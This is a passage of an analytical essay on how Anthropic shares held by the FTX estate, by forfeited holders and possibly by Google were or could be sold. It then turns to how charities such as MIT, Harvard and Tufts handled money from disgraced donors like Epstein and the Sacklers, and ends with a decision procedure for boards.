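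The right can also lower the bids. The company knows more about its prospects than any outsider does, so it or an insider will match an offer that is too low and let the sale go ahead if the offer is too high. A bidder therefore wins mainly by overpaying, and a careful one will bid less or stay away. Creditors bear the loss, so their lawyers have a reason to attack the clause.

Disputes over consent rights are more often negotiated than decided by a court. Suppose a Saudi fund had offered 10% more than ATIC for the same shares. Anthropic's refusal would have cost the creditors $50 million, enough to pay for a long legal fight. In fact, the estate could sell every share at the latest valuation without Saudi money, so it had little reason to go to court. Bidders for a private company's shares also need financial information that only the company can give them, so an estate has good reason to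 stay on good terms with the company even if the company's contractual rights are doubtful.

Anthropic has found limits on share sales harder to enforce without court supervision. In May 2026 it named eight firms that were offering its shares "in violation of our transfer restrictions" and told investors that such purchases would not be valid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). It removed half of the firms from the list after a backlash, and The Next Web criticized it for naming them without contacting them first. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would do little to enforce the restrictions, because a legal fight to remove a few small investors could delay its stock market listing.

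Many such investors buy part of a fund that holds shares, so the name on the company's register doesn't change. A bankruptcy estate has to disclose its buyers and prices in court filings, so a company can police its sales much more easily.

### What Anthropic lost, and what the creditors gave up

Anthropic lost some control over who owned its stock when the estate sold its shares. For about 18 months after the bankruptcy, the company also could not say who would own a large block of that stock. During that time, investors could buy shares from the estate instead of new shares from Anthropic, which may have made the company's own fundraising slightly harder. The sale did not dilute other shareholders, because the estate sold existing shares.

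The creditors gave up far more, at least in hindsight. The amount depends on two changes since 2024. Anthropic issued new shares, which reduced the fraction of the company that FTX's old shares represent, and it evidently split its stock, which turned each old share into several new ones. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the listing price, which implies about 18 billion shares. In early 2024, a valuation of $18.4 billion at $30 a share implied about 613 million. Shares issued to new investors could not plausibly account for all of this 29-fold increase.

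| Calculation | Result at the listing price | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 7.84% of $1.5 trillion | $117.6 billion | Ignores the new shares |
| 44.5 million shares at $83 | $3.7 billion | Ignores the split |
| 445 million shares at $83 | About $37 billion | Assumes each old share became ten |

EconoTimes published the first figure and acknowledged that it did not account for later dilution. Axios faced the same problem in February 2024, when it estimated from the original investment that the stake could sell for well over $2 billion.

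The third figure is the most credible, although the ten-for-one split is an inference. Grigera Naón's value of $35 billion, from three days before the listing, matches 445 million shares at $78, the top of the price range at the time. Two other FTX executives, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, put $50 million into Anthropic's 2022 funding round, which allows a second check. Shopifreaks' *US Marshals sold the Anthropic stake* (2026) gives a recent value of $2.62 billion for their shares, presumably at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May. If FTX paid the same price per share, its stake would have been worth ten times as much, or $26 billion. Adjusting that for the rise in Anthropic's value and for the shares it sold at the listing gives about $39 billion.

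Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November (Novaknown, 2026, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*). On the ten-for-one assumption, the estate's old stake was worth $43 billion at the first price and $36 billion at the second. Both amounts are more than twice the $16.5 billion that FTX's repayment plan might eventually distribute.

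The estate's managers made a reasonable decision to sell, given what they knew, although Bankman-Fried has criticized them for it. Nobody could foresee a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and customers had little to gain from a rise once the estate could pay their claims with interest, because the bankruptcy had fixed those claims at November 2022 prices. If Anthropic had failed, though, customers would have borne much of the loss. Part of any large gain might have gone instead to FTX's own investors, such as the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Paradigm, which Axios thought could be in line for money left over after the creditors were paid.

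A company should therefore expect an estate to sell as soon as it can get a fair price, even if the shares are likely to rise.

### When the government is behind the sale

Ellison and Singh forfeited their Anthropic shares to the US government under plea deals. The US Marshals Service, which sells forfeited property, sold the shares in 2025 to investors who already owned Anthropic stock, according to Shopifreaks' summary of a Business Insider report. The sale brought in no new owner, which kept disruption to Anthropic to a minimum. It was less satisfactory for FTX's victims, because the Marshals did not disclose the price and there was no sign that the victims had received the money. Outside analysts' estimates of the price ranged from $250 million to $1.1 billion.

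An antitrust case could have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, which would have been a much larger sale. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed, among other remedies, that Google give up its holdings in AI companies whose products might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic. The department worried that Google could use such stakes to influence the companies most likely to challenge it.

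Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In March the department dropped the demand, saying that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. It asked instead that Google notify the government before making new AI investments. Google never had to sell, so the case shows only how such a sale might have worked.

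A stake at Google's 15% limit would have been worth about $9 billion at the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, roughly seven times what the FTX estate raised. Every buyer would have known that Google had to sell by a certain date. If the deadline had forced a 20% discount, Google would have lost almost $2 billion, and Anthropic might have suffered too, because new investors would have pointed to the lower price. Anthropic would have had to sell 4.9% of the company to raise $3 billion at the full valuation, but 6.1% at a valuation 20% lower.

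| | FTX bankruptcy | Forfeiture by Ellison and Singh | Proposed Google sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The estate | US Marshals | Google |
| Purpose | Money for creditors | Turning forfeited property into cash | More competition in search |
| Time pressure | Moderate; the estate could wait | Apparently little | High if the court had set a deadline |
| Test for buyers | Price and good faith | Not public; existing investors bought | Probably independence from Google |
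| Anthropic's influence | Could reject buyers | Unknown | Could argue against the sale in court |
| Business ties with the seller | None of importance | None | Google also supplied computing power |

An antitrust sale differs most from a bankruptcy in the last row. Anthropic needed nothing more from FTX once FTX had paid for its shares. Google supplied chips and data centers, and might have been less generous with them after losing its share of Anthropic's gains. But a forced sale would also have removed a shareholder that competes with Anthropic, which might have made the company more independent. Anthropic's objection dealt with the money and the rivalry with OpenAI, which suggests that it considered Google's capital worth the entanglement, at least in 2025.

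Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, Google could sell its shares gradually on the open market. Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, those shares would generally gain votes when sold, unlike the shares FTX's estate sold. The founders' fixed majority limits the damage, but a company without such a majority should not copy this rule.

### What a company can agree on in advance

The simplest and most useful protection is to sell large early investors shares that carry no votes, even after they are resold. The company doesn't need a judge to enforce this protection or cash to use it. Anthropic had sold FTX shares of this kind, which is the main reason the sale of FTX's stake did so little harm.

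A ban on certain buyers should apply to all sales and name the excluded groups before anyone knows who the bidders are. A ban on "direct competitors and companies controlled by foreign governments" is easier to defend in court than an objection to the one fund that bid the most. The company should extend the ban to indirect sales, so that a holder cannot get around it by selling the fund that owns the shares. It also has to decide early how to treat states whose money it might later want. A ban on all foreign governments would have excluded ATIC in 2024, but it would also have made it awkward for Anthropic to accept Qatari money the next year.

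Alongside the ban, the company can give existing investors a transferable right of first refusal with a short deadline, perhaps 15 days. A short deadline delays bidders less and gives a judge less reason to set the right aside. The company can also promise to give serious bidders financial information if the estate agrees to consult it about buyers. To prepare for an antitrust order, the company should keep its computing contracts separate from the investment, so that a supplier that has to sell its shares still has to deliver the chips.

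All of this makes the shares harder to sell, so investors will pay less for them. Suppose stricter terms had lowered the price FTX would pay by 5%. FTX would then have received about 5.3% more shares for the same $500 million. On the ten-for-one assumption, those extra shares would have been worth almost $2 billion at the listing price, at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders.

The 5% is a guess, and the real cost varies widely from one term to another. Few investors plan to sell to a direct competitor or a foreign government, so a narrow ban should cost little. A general right to refuse any buyer costs more, because an investor who needs cash quickly might be unable to sell. Young companies that badly need money will find even the cheaper terms hard to get, and should start with the votes.

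## When a donor is disgraced but not bankrupt

When a disgraced donor is still solvent, the charity's board has five options and can combine them.

| Choice | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | It continues to pay for good work | The charity still benefits from someone it condemns |
| Return it | It ends the tie clearly | It enriches the wrongdoer, and the law may forbid it |
| Pass it to victims | It helps the people harmed, or people like them | It may fall outside the charity's purposes |
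| Remove the donor's name | It ends a public honor at little cost | It may break the gift agreement |
| Refuse further gifts | It needs nobody's permission if no contract requires acceptance | It leaves a hole in the budget |

Keeping the donor's past gifts and refusing new ones are usually the simplest choices legally, because a charity must use its assets for its own purposes. A university's purposes may be broad enough to cover a grant to a rape crisis center, but a nonprofit that exists only to study AI may need approval from a regulator or court to make the same grant. In England, trustees who feel morally obliged to give money away can ask the Charity Commission for authority to do so.

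To change the restriction on a gift, a charity generally needs the donor's consent or a court's approval, under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. Passing the money on quickly is also risky, because the charity might have to pay the same sum again if the donor later goes bankrupt.

### Epstein's gifts to MIT

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accepted nine gifts from the financier Jeffrey Epstein after he became a convicted sex offender in 2008, when he pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution. Federal agents arrested him again in July 2019 on sex-trafficking charges, and he died in jail the next month. MIT then hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) drew on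 interviews with 59 people and a collection of more than 610,000 emails and other documents.

| Date | Amount | Whose work it supported | What MIT's administration knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI | Epstein had no criminal record yet |
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 | Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering | Fundraising staff found the conviction in November but told no senior official |
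| May 2013 | $100,000 | Joi Ito, director of the Media Lab | Three vice presidents knew of the conviction and kept the gift |
| November 2013 to September 2014 | $300,000 | Joscha Bach, an AI researcher | MIT accepted the gifts under conditions the three had set |
| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 | Neri Oxman, a Media Lab professor | The same conditions applied |
| June 2017 | $125,000 | Seth Lloyd | Lloyd told the gift office that Epstein was the donor |

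Epstein meant his 2012 gifts to MIT as a test. Other universities had turned him down, and he wrote to Lloyd that he would send two payments "to see if the line jingles." Lloyd gave MIT's staff only the name of Epstein's assistant. When the assistant named Epstein a week later, the MIT fundraiser did not recognize the name, and the university sent Epstein a thank-you letter with its president's signature.

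MIT's donor vetting came closer to working in 2013. Ito looked Epstein up online and asked influential acquaintances about him, some of whom were Epstein's friends. A Media Lab employee sent Ito the Wikipedia article on Epstein and warned that the lab perhaps should not work with him. When an unsolicited $100,000 arrived from Epstein in May, the fundraising office was ready to send it back. Ito objected, and three vice presidents agreed that MIT would accept Epstein's money as a compromise if the gifts were anonymous, fairly small and unrestricted.

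None of the three conditions worked well. The next gift paid for the work of one researcher, Bach, whom Epstein had introduced to Ito. In late 2014 Israel Ruiz, one of the three administrators, told Ito that gifts below $10 million were tentatively acceptable, though Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at a time. Epstein also ignored the ban on publicity. His websites advertised his support for MIT, and his foundation issued press releases falsely claiming that it had paid for an art restoration project and a children's programming language there. When a Reuters reporter asked about the relationship in 2015, the Media Lab denied these claims without mentioning the real gifts.

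Keeping Epstein's gifts anonymous misled MIT's own leaders more than it restrained him. Staff relabeled the gifts as anonymous in the donor database. When Robert Millard, the chairman of MIT's governing board, asked for the files on Epstein in 2016, an adviser checked the database and found no giving history. Millard was the person best placed to stop the relationship, but he did not learn that MIT had been taking Epstein's money for years. Epstein also visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 without the senior administration's knowledge.

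The money was trivial for MIT. The nine later gifts came to $750,000 over six years, or $125,000 a year, while MIT received more than $600 million in donations in 2019. The hope of more money kept the relationship going. Ito pitched Epstein a $12 million fellowship program and a professorship worth several million dollars, but Epstein funded neither.

Junior staff at the Media Lab finally ended Epstein's donations. In February 2019, after new press reports about his crimes, they began returning a $25,000 gift before telling Ito. One of them pointed out that the lab had just given an award to founders of the #MeToo movement. The next month MIT decided to stop taking Epstein's money.

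Ito resigned in September 2019 and Ruiz gave notice in December. According to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020), MIT put Lloyd on paid leave after the report came out. MIT had promised in August to donate as much as it had ever received from Epstein, and it gave away the full $850,000. MIT News named four groups for survivors of sexual abuse that would share the money. MIT had also hired two law firms.

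MIT's governing board commended the employees whose warnings had gone unheeded and asked for a proper gift policy. Two faculty committees proposed one that included questions to ask about each gift and a record of past recommendations to serve as precedents, according to The Tech's *Ad hoc faculty committees formed in response to MIT’s Epstein ties* (2021). MIT tried a stricter review for six months, in which a committee examined about 150 gifts and a staff group examined almost 600 smaller ones. Reif, in *Future of gift acceptance*, then made the committee permanent, with two seats for faculty and a yearly self-assessment. A small nonprofit can copy the useful part by giving one person outside fundraising the right to refer any gift to the board.

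### Harvard refused the money but not the man

Harvard handled Epstein's money better than MIT did. Its president, Drew Faust, decided in 2008 to accept no more gifts from him, and in 2013 a dean refused several professors' request to reconsider. Harvard had received $9,179,000 from Epstein between 1998 and 2007. *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein’s Connections to Harvard*, an internal review that Bacow published in 2020, found no gifts after his conviction.

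But Epstein kept his access to Harvard. He had helped found a research program there, and he visited it more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018, over four times his known visits to MIT. He also introduced other donors to Harvard scientists. Fundraising staff knew this and did nothing to discourage it, since no policy defined what a ban on a donor covered. Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, put the gifts Epstein helped bring in from the investor Leon Black at $7 million. Black and another donor told Harvard that they had given their own money by their own choice, and the review found nothing to contradict them.

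Raskin called the 2020 review incomplete and wrote that it had missed donations Epstein made after the ban, though his letter is a politician's demand for records, not a finding. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Epstein Probe Widened* reported that the Hasty Pudding Institute, which supports a student theater company at Harvard, had received at least $375,000 from him between 2013 and 2019. Harvard opened a new inquiry in November 2025 and widened it three months later to include donors and more faculty. The new inquiry alone shows that an incomplete review can prolong a scandal for years.

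### Taking down the Sackler name

The Sackler family gave large sums to museums and universities, and several of its members owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2020. The family stayed rich, and its members have denied wrongdoing.

Tufts University had received about $15 million from the family and Purdue since 1980, and it asked a former federal prosecutor to find out whether the money had influenced its teaching. He found no serious distortion but some appearance of influence. In December 2019 Tufts removed the name from its buildings and programs, kept the money, and set up a $3 million fund for work on addiction. The Louvre in Paris had taken the name down that summer. New York's Metropolitan Museum stopped accepting gifts from the family members linked to Purdue in 2019, but left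 the name on its walls until December 2021, when it announced the removal jointly with the family.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had a harder problem because their Sackler money was in restricted funds. They had also advised on opioid policy. After The New York Times reported on the gifts in 2023, the Academies asked a court in early 2024 to let them drop the Sackler name and use about $30 million for other work.

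| Institution | How long it took | What it made public | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | About four months to investigate | The full report, by outside lawyers, with most names | It gave away an equal sum, $850,000 |
| Harvard | Almost eight months to investigate | A report by its own general counsel, with outside help | It gave away what was unspent, $200,937 |
| Tufts | Less than a year from inquiry to removal | An outside report | It kept the gifts and added $3 million for addiction work |
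| Metropolitan Museum | About two and a half years from refusing gifts to removing the name | A joint announcement with the family | It kept the gifts |
| National Academies | More than half a year from the news report to the petition | A court petition | It asked to change the restrictions |

Harvard gave away only about 2% of what it had received from Epstein, while MIT gave away 100%. Harvard's choice is easier to defend than that comparison suggests, because it had received the money before his conviction and had already spent nearly all of it, whereas MIT had accepted money from him knowing about the conviction.

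Whether an institution can remove a donor's name depends heavily on the gift agreement. Leslie Wexner, a retail billionaire who employed Epstein as a financial adviser for decades, gave $35 million to put his family's name on a building at the Harvard Kennedy School. He has repeatedly denied any part in Epstein's crimes. In June 2026 Harvard turned down a request to remove the name, citing "legal obligations." According to The Harvard Crimson's *Weinstein Forms Harvard Kennedy School Working Group to ‘Contextualize’ Wexner-Epstein Ties* (2026), a seven-person group is now working out how to explain Wexner's ties to Epstein instead. MIT reserves the right to revoke a name if the association could seriously damage the institute, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A similar clause in Wexner's gift agreement might have spared the Kennedy School the dispute.

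Removing a donor's name can also become a substitute for finding out what happened. Interlochen, an arts school in Michigan, took Epstein's name off a lodge after his 2008 conviction. It hired a law firm to investigate sexual abuse by staff only in 2024, and later extended that inquiry to Epstein. White (2026), in *Investigation revealed 'devastating' reports of sexual misconduct at school supported by Epstein*, reported that two former attendees had described sexual conduct by Epstein.

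### What the Epstein files added about AI

Epstein organized a conference on AI with Minsky in 2002, and one of his websites later claimed that "Jeffrey Epstein AI" sponsored leading AI scientists. The US Justice Department has since released millions of pages from its files on him. Some of them document payments from Epstein that the recipients' institutions had not disclosed, though appearing in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing.

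*San Francisco AI exec had kids' Menlo Park tuition paid for*, a news report based on the files, describes payments to Bach that went beyond research to cover flights, rent and his children's private school fees. Bach now runs the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI since the 1980s, published his own account, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, partly for readers who had come across him because of the files.

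The clearest effect on an AI company came through a director's friendship with Epstein. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023. Emails showed that he had stayed in close contact with Epstein until July 2019, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had left OpenAI's board and was resigning from Harvard. A director's ties to a disgraced person can therefore draw a safety-focused organization into a scandal even if the organization never took that person's money.

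Payments to individuals are also easy to miss. Lloyd put a $60,000 gift from Epstein into a personal bank account in 2005 or 2006, and Epstein invested $1.25 million in two of Ito's private ventures. None of this money appeared among MIT's donations. An organization that searches only its own accounts after a scandal will miss such payments, so it has to ask its staff and directors about them.

### Is it wrong to use tainted money?

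The argument goes back to at least 1905, when the minister Washington Gladden objected to a missionary board accepting $100,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, calling it tainted money. Defenders of such gifts usually reply that money does more good in a charity than in a bad person's pocket. Several people gave Ito this advice about Epstein. Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's co-founder, wrote that he would take money from Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian politician, "so why not Jeff."

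This reply is strong if the donor would otherwise spend the money on a yacht. It is weaker if he would give it to another good charity, because the money would then do good anyway. It also leaves out what the donor gets in return. Epstein wanted respectability, and in Raskin's account, Epstein's publicist asked for a link from a Harvard website because it "would be very helpful." Respectability was more dangerous for him to have than for most people, because it gave him access to people who might otherwise have avoided him. If a gift gives a donor cover to go on harming people, the recipient has to weigh that harm against the research the gift pays for, and $125,000 a year of research is not much to weigh against it.

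A separate objection is complicity, the idea that a charity should not share in the proceeds of a wrong, even if accepting them changes nothing. This objection is strongest when the wrong produced the money, as with profits from OxyContin. The victims then also have a better moral claim to the money than the charity does. The objection is weaker when the donor got rich honestly and committed an unrelated crime. Harvard relied on a similar distinction in 2024 when it refused to take Arthur Sackler's name off a museum, since he had died in 1987, before OxyContin existed. But the line can be hard to draw. Wexner, for example, says that Epstein siphoned millions of dollars from him, so some of the money Epstein gave away may have been stolen.

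Lloyd and Ito had a different defense. Lloyd told the investigators that staying in touch with Epstein might help rehabilitate him, and witnesses described Ito as a believer in redemption. Neither man had to take Epstein's money to act on these views, and both had an interest in believing that he had changed.

People disagree most about anonymity. Its defenders argue that a secret gift does good without improving the donor's reputation. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig made this case in a 2019 essay about Ito, arguing that if a university takes a criminal's money at all, it should take it only anonymously. But he concluded that MIT should not have taken Epstein's money, because discovery of the gifts would hurt victims of abuse.

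The facts at MIT make the case for anonymity look even weaker. A donor can break the promise of silence at any time, and the insiders he wants to impress know about the gift anyway, while the people most likely to object do not. In 2004 Epstein gave $25,000 that went to Harvard's women's rugby team. The players had no chance to refuse the money because, as Athletic Business' *Harvard Reportedly Concealed $25K Donation From Jeffrey Epstein to Women's Rugby Program* reports, they believed Summers had answered their appeal for help.

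When Ito asked about an anonymous gift, Millard replied that anonymous was "not the same as secret." Many donors ask for anonymity out of modesty or to avoid other requests for money. In this case MIT imposed it, and nobody the investigators interviewed could remember MIT doing so for any other donor. Inside Philanthropy's *Think Before You Ask* advises fundraisers never to use anonymity to cover up infamy. If a charity would be ashamed to tell its own staff who a donor is, it should refuse the gift.

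### How much a tainted donor damages a reputation

There is little evidence on the size of the damage. In *Dirty money* (2017), the psychologists Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman ran eight experiments on how people react to money with a bad history. Participants were less willing to take stolen money for themselves, but said they would donate it. This suggests that people may find it more acceptable to give tainted money away than to keep it. However, participants were judging their own use of the money, and people may judge a charity more or less strictly.

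Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the effective altruism movement, surveyed the movement's members in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Most still trusted the movement's organizations, but 31% had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures.

The damage lasted at least a year. Average satisfaction fell from 6.99 at the end of 2022 to 6.77 in a second survey around the start of 2024. The true decline was probably larger, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer. But the movement had other controversies in 2023, so FTX cannot account for all of the decline.

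The general public had less of an opinion to change. Rethink Priorities estimated in spring 2022 that only about 3% to 7% of Americans had heard of effective altruism, depending on how strictly it counted. Most AI safety nonprofits are even less well known, so they should worry less about the public and more about the few hundred people who fund them, work for them or use their findings. At MIT, too, employees were the first to object.

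These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a typical tainted gift, because Bankman-Fried was also one of the movement's most prominent members and its leaders had vouched for him. A group that accepted a single grant from a stranger and never vouched for the donor would have less to explain.

### A procedure for the board

A board can take the decisions in an order that puts the urgent and reversible ones first.

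1. Stop spending the donor's money, and hand the matter to directors who had no part in winning it.
2. List every gift, pledge, visit and introduction, and every payment to staff or directors personally.
3. Decide whether to accept more, and define what a refusal covers.
4. Decide about the name.
5. Decide about the unspent money, and then about the spent money.
6. Publish the sums, the dates and who knew what, all at once.

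Suppose a research group spends $3 million a year and has $1 million in unrestricted reserves. A property developer has given it $1.2 million over three years. The group has spent $1 million of this and is holding the other $200,000 for a fellowship in his name. He has also pledged $400,000 for next year. He then pleads guilty to bribing inspectors to approve a building that collapsed and injured 40 tenants.

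The group can afford to refuse the pledge. Its other income is $2.6 million, so the shortfall would be $400,000 a year and its reserves would last 30 months. It can also compare the pledge with what accepting it might cost. Accepting loses money if it drives away more than

$400,000 ÷ $2.6 million = 15%

of the group's other income. One large donor's departure could do that. The refusal should also cover introductions to the developer's friends and invitations to the group's events, which Harvard's ban left open.

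If the developer instead provides half the budget, accepting his $1.5 million would lose money only if every other donor left, so on purely financial grounds the group should always take it. A group that dependent should ask another funder for a bridging grant before it decides, because it can no longer trust its own judgment of the developer.

The name should come off the fellowship unless the gift agreement forbids it. Giving away as much as the developer gave, as MIT did with Epstein, would cost the group $1.2 million, more than its entire reserve. Giving away only the unspent $200,000, as Harvard did with its unspent Epstein money, seems right here, since the group spent the rest in good faith and the fortune came partly from the business that hurt the tenants. The group would need consent from the developer or a court to lift the restriction on the gift, and legal advice on whether the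 group's purposes allow a payment to the tenants. If they don't, it can keep the fellowship under another name.

The group should wait to pay, though, because the tenants will probably sue, and if they bankrupt the developer, his trustee could claim the same $200,000. The group can announce immediately that it has set the money aside and explain the delay.

If the developer had only been accused, the group would have less reason to act on the name or the old gifts. It should still pause the pledge, tell its staff, and set a date to review the evidence, perhaps in three months. MIT's officials never set such a date, and they kept applying their 2013 compromise even after Epstein had openly broken it.
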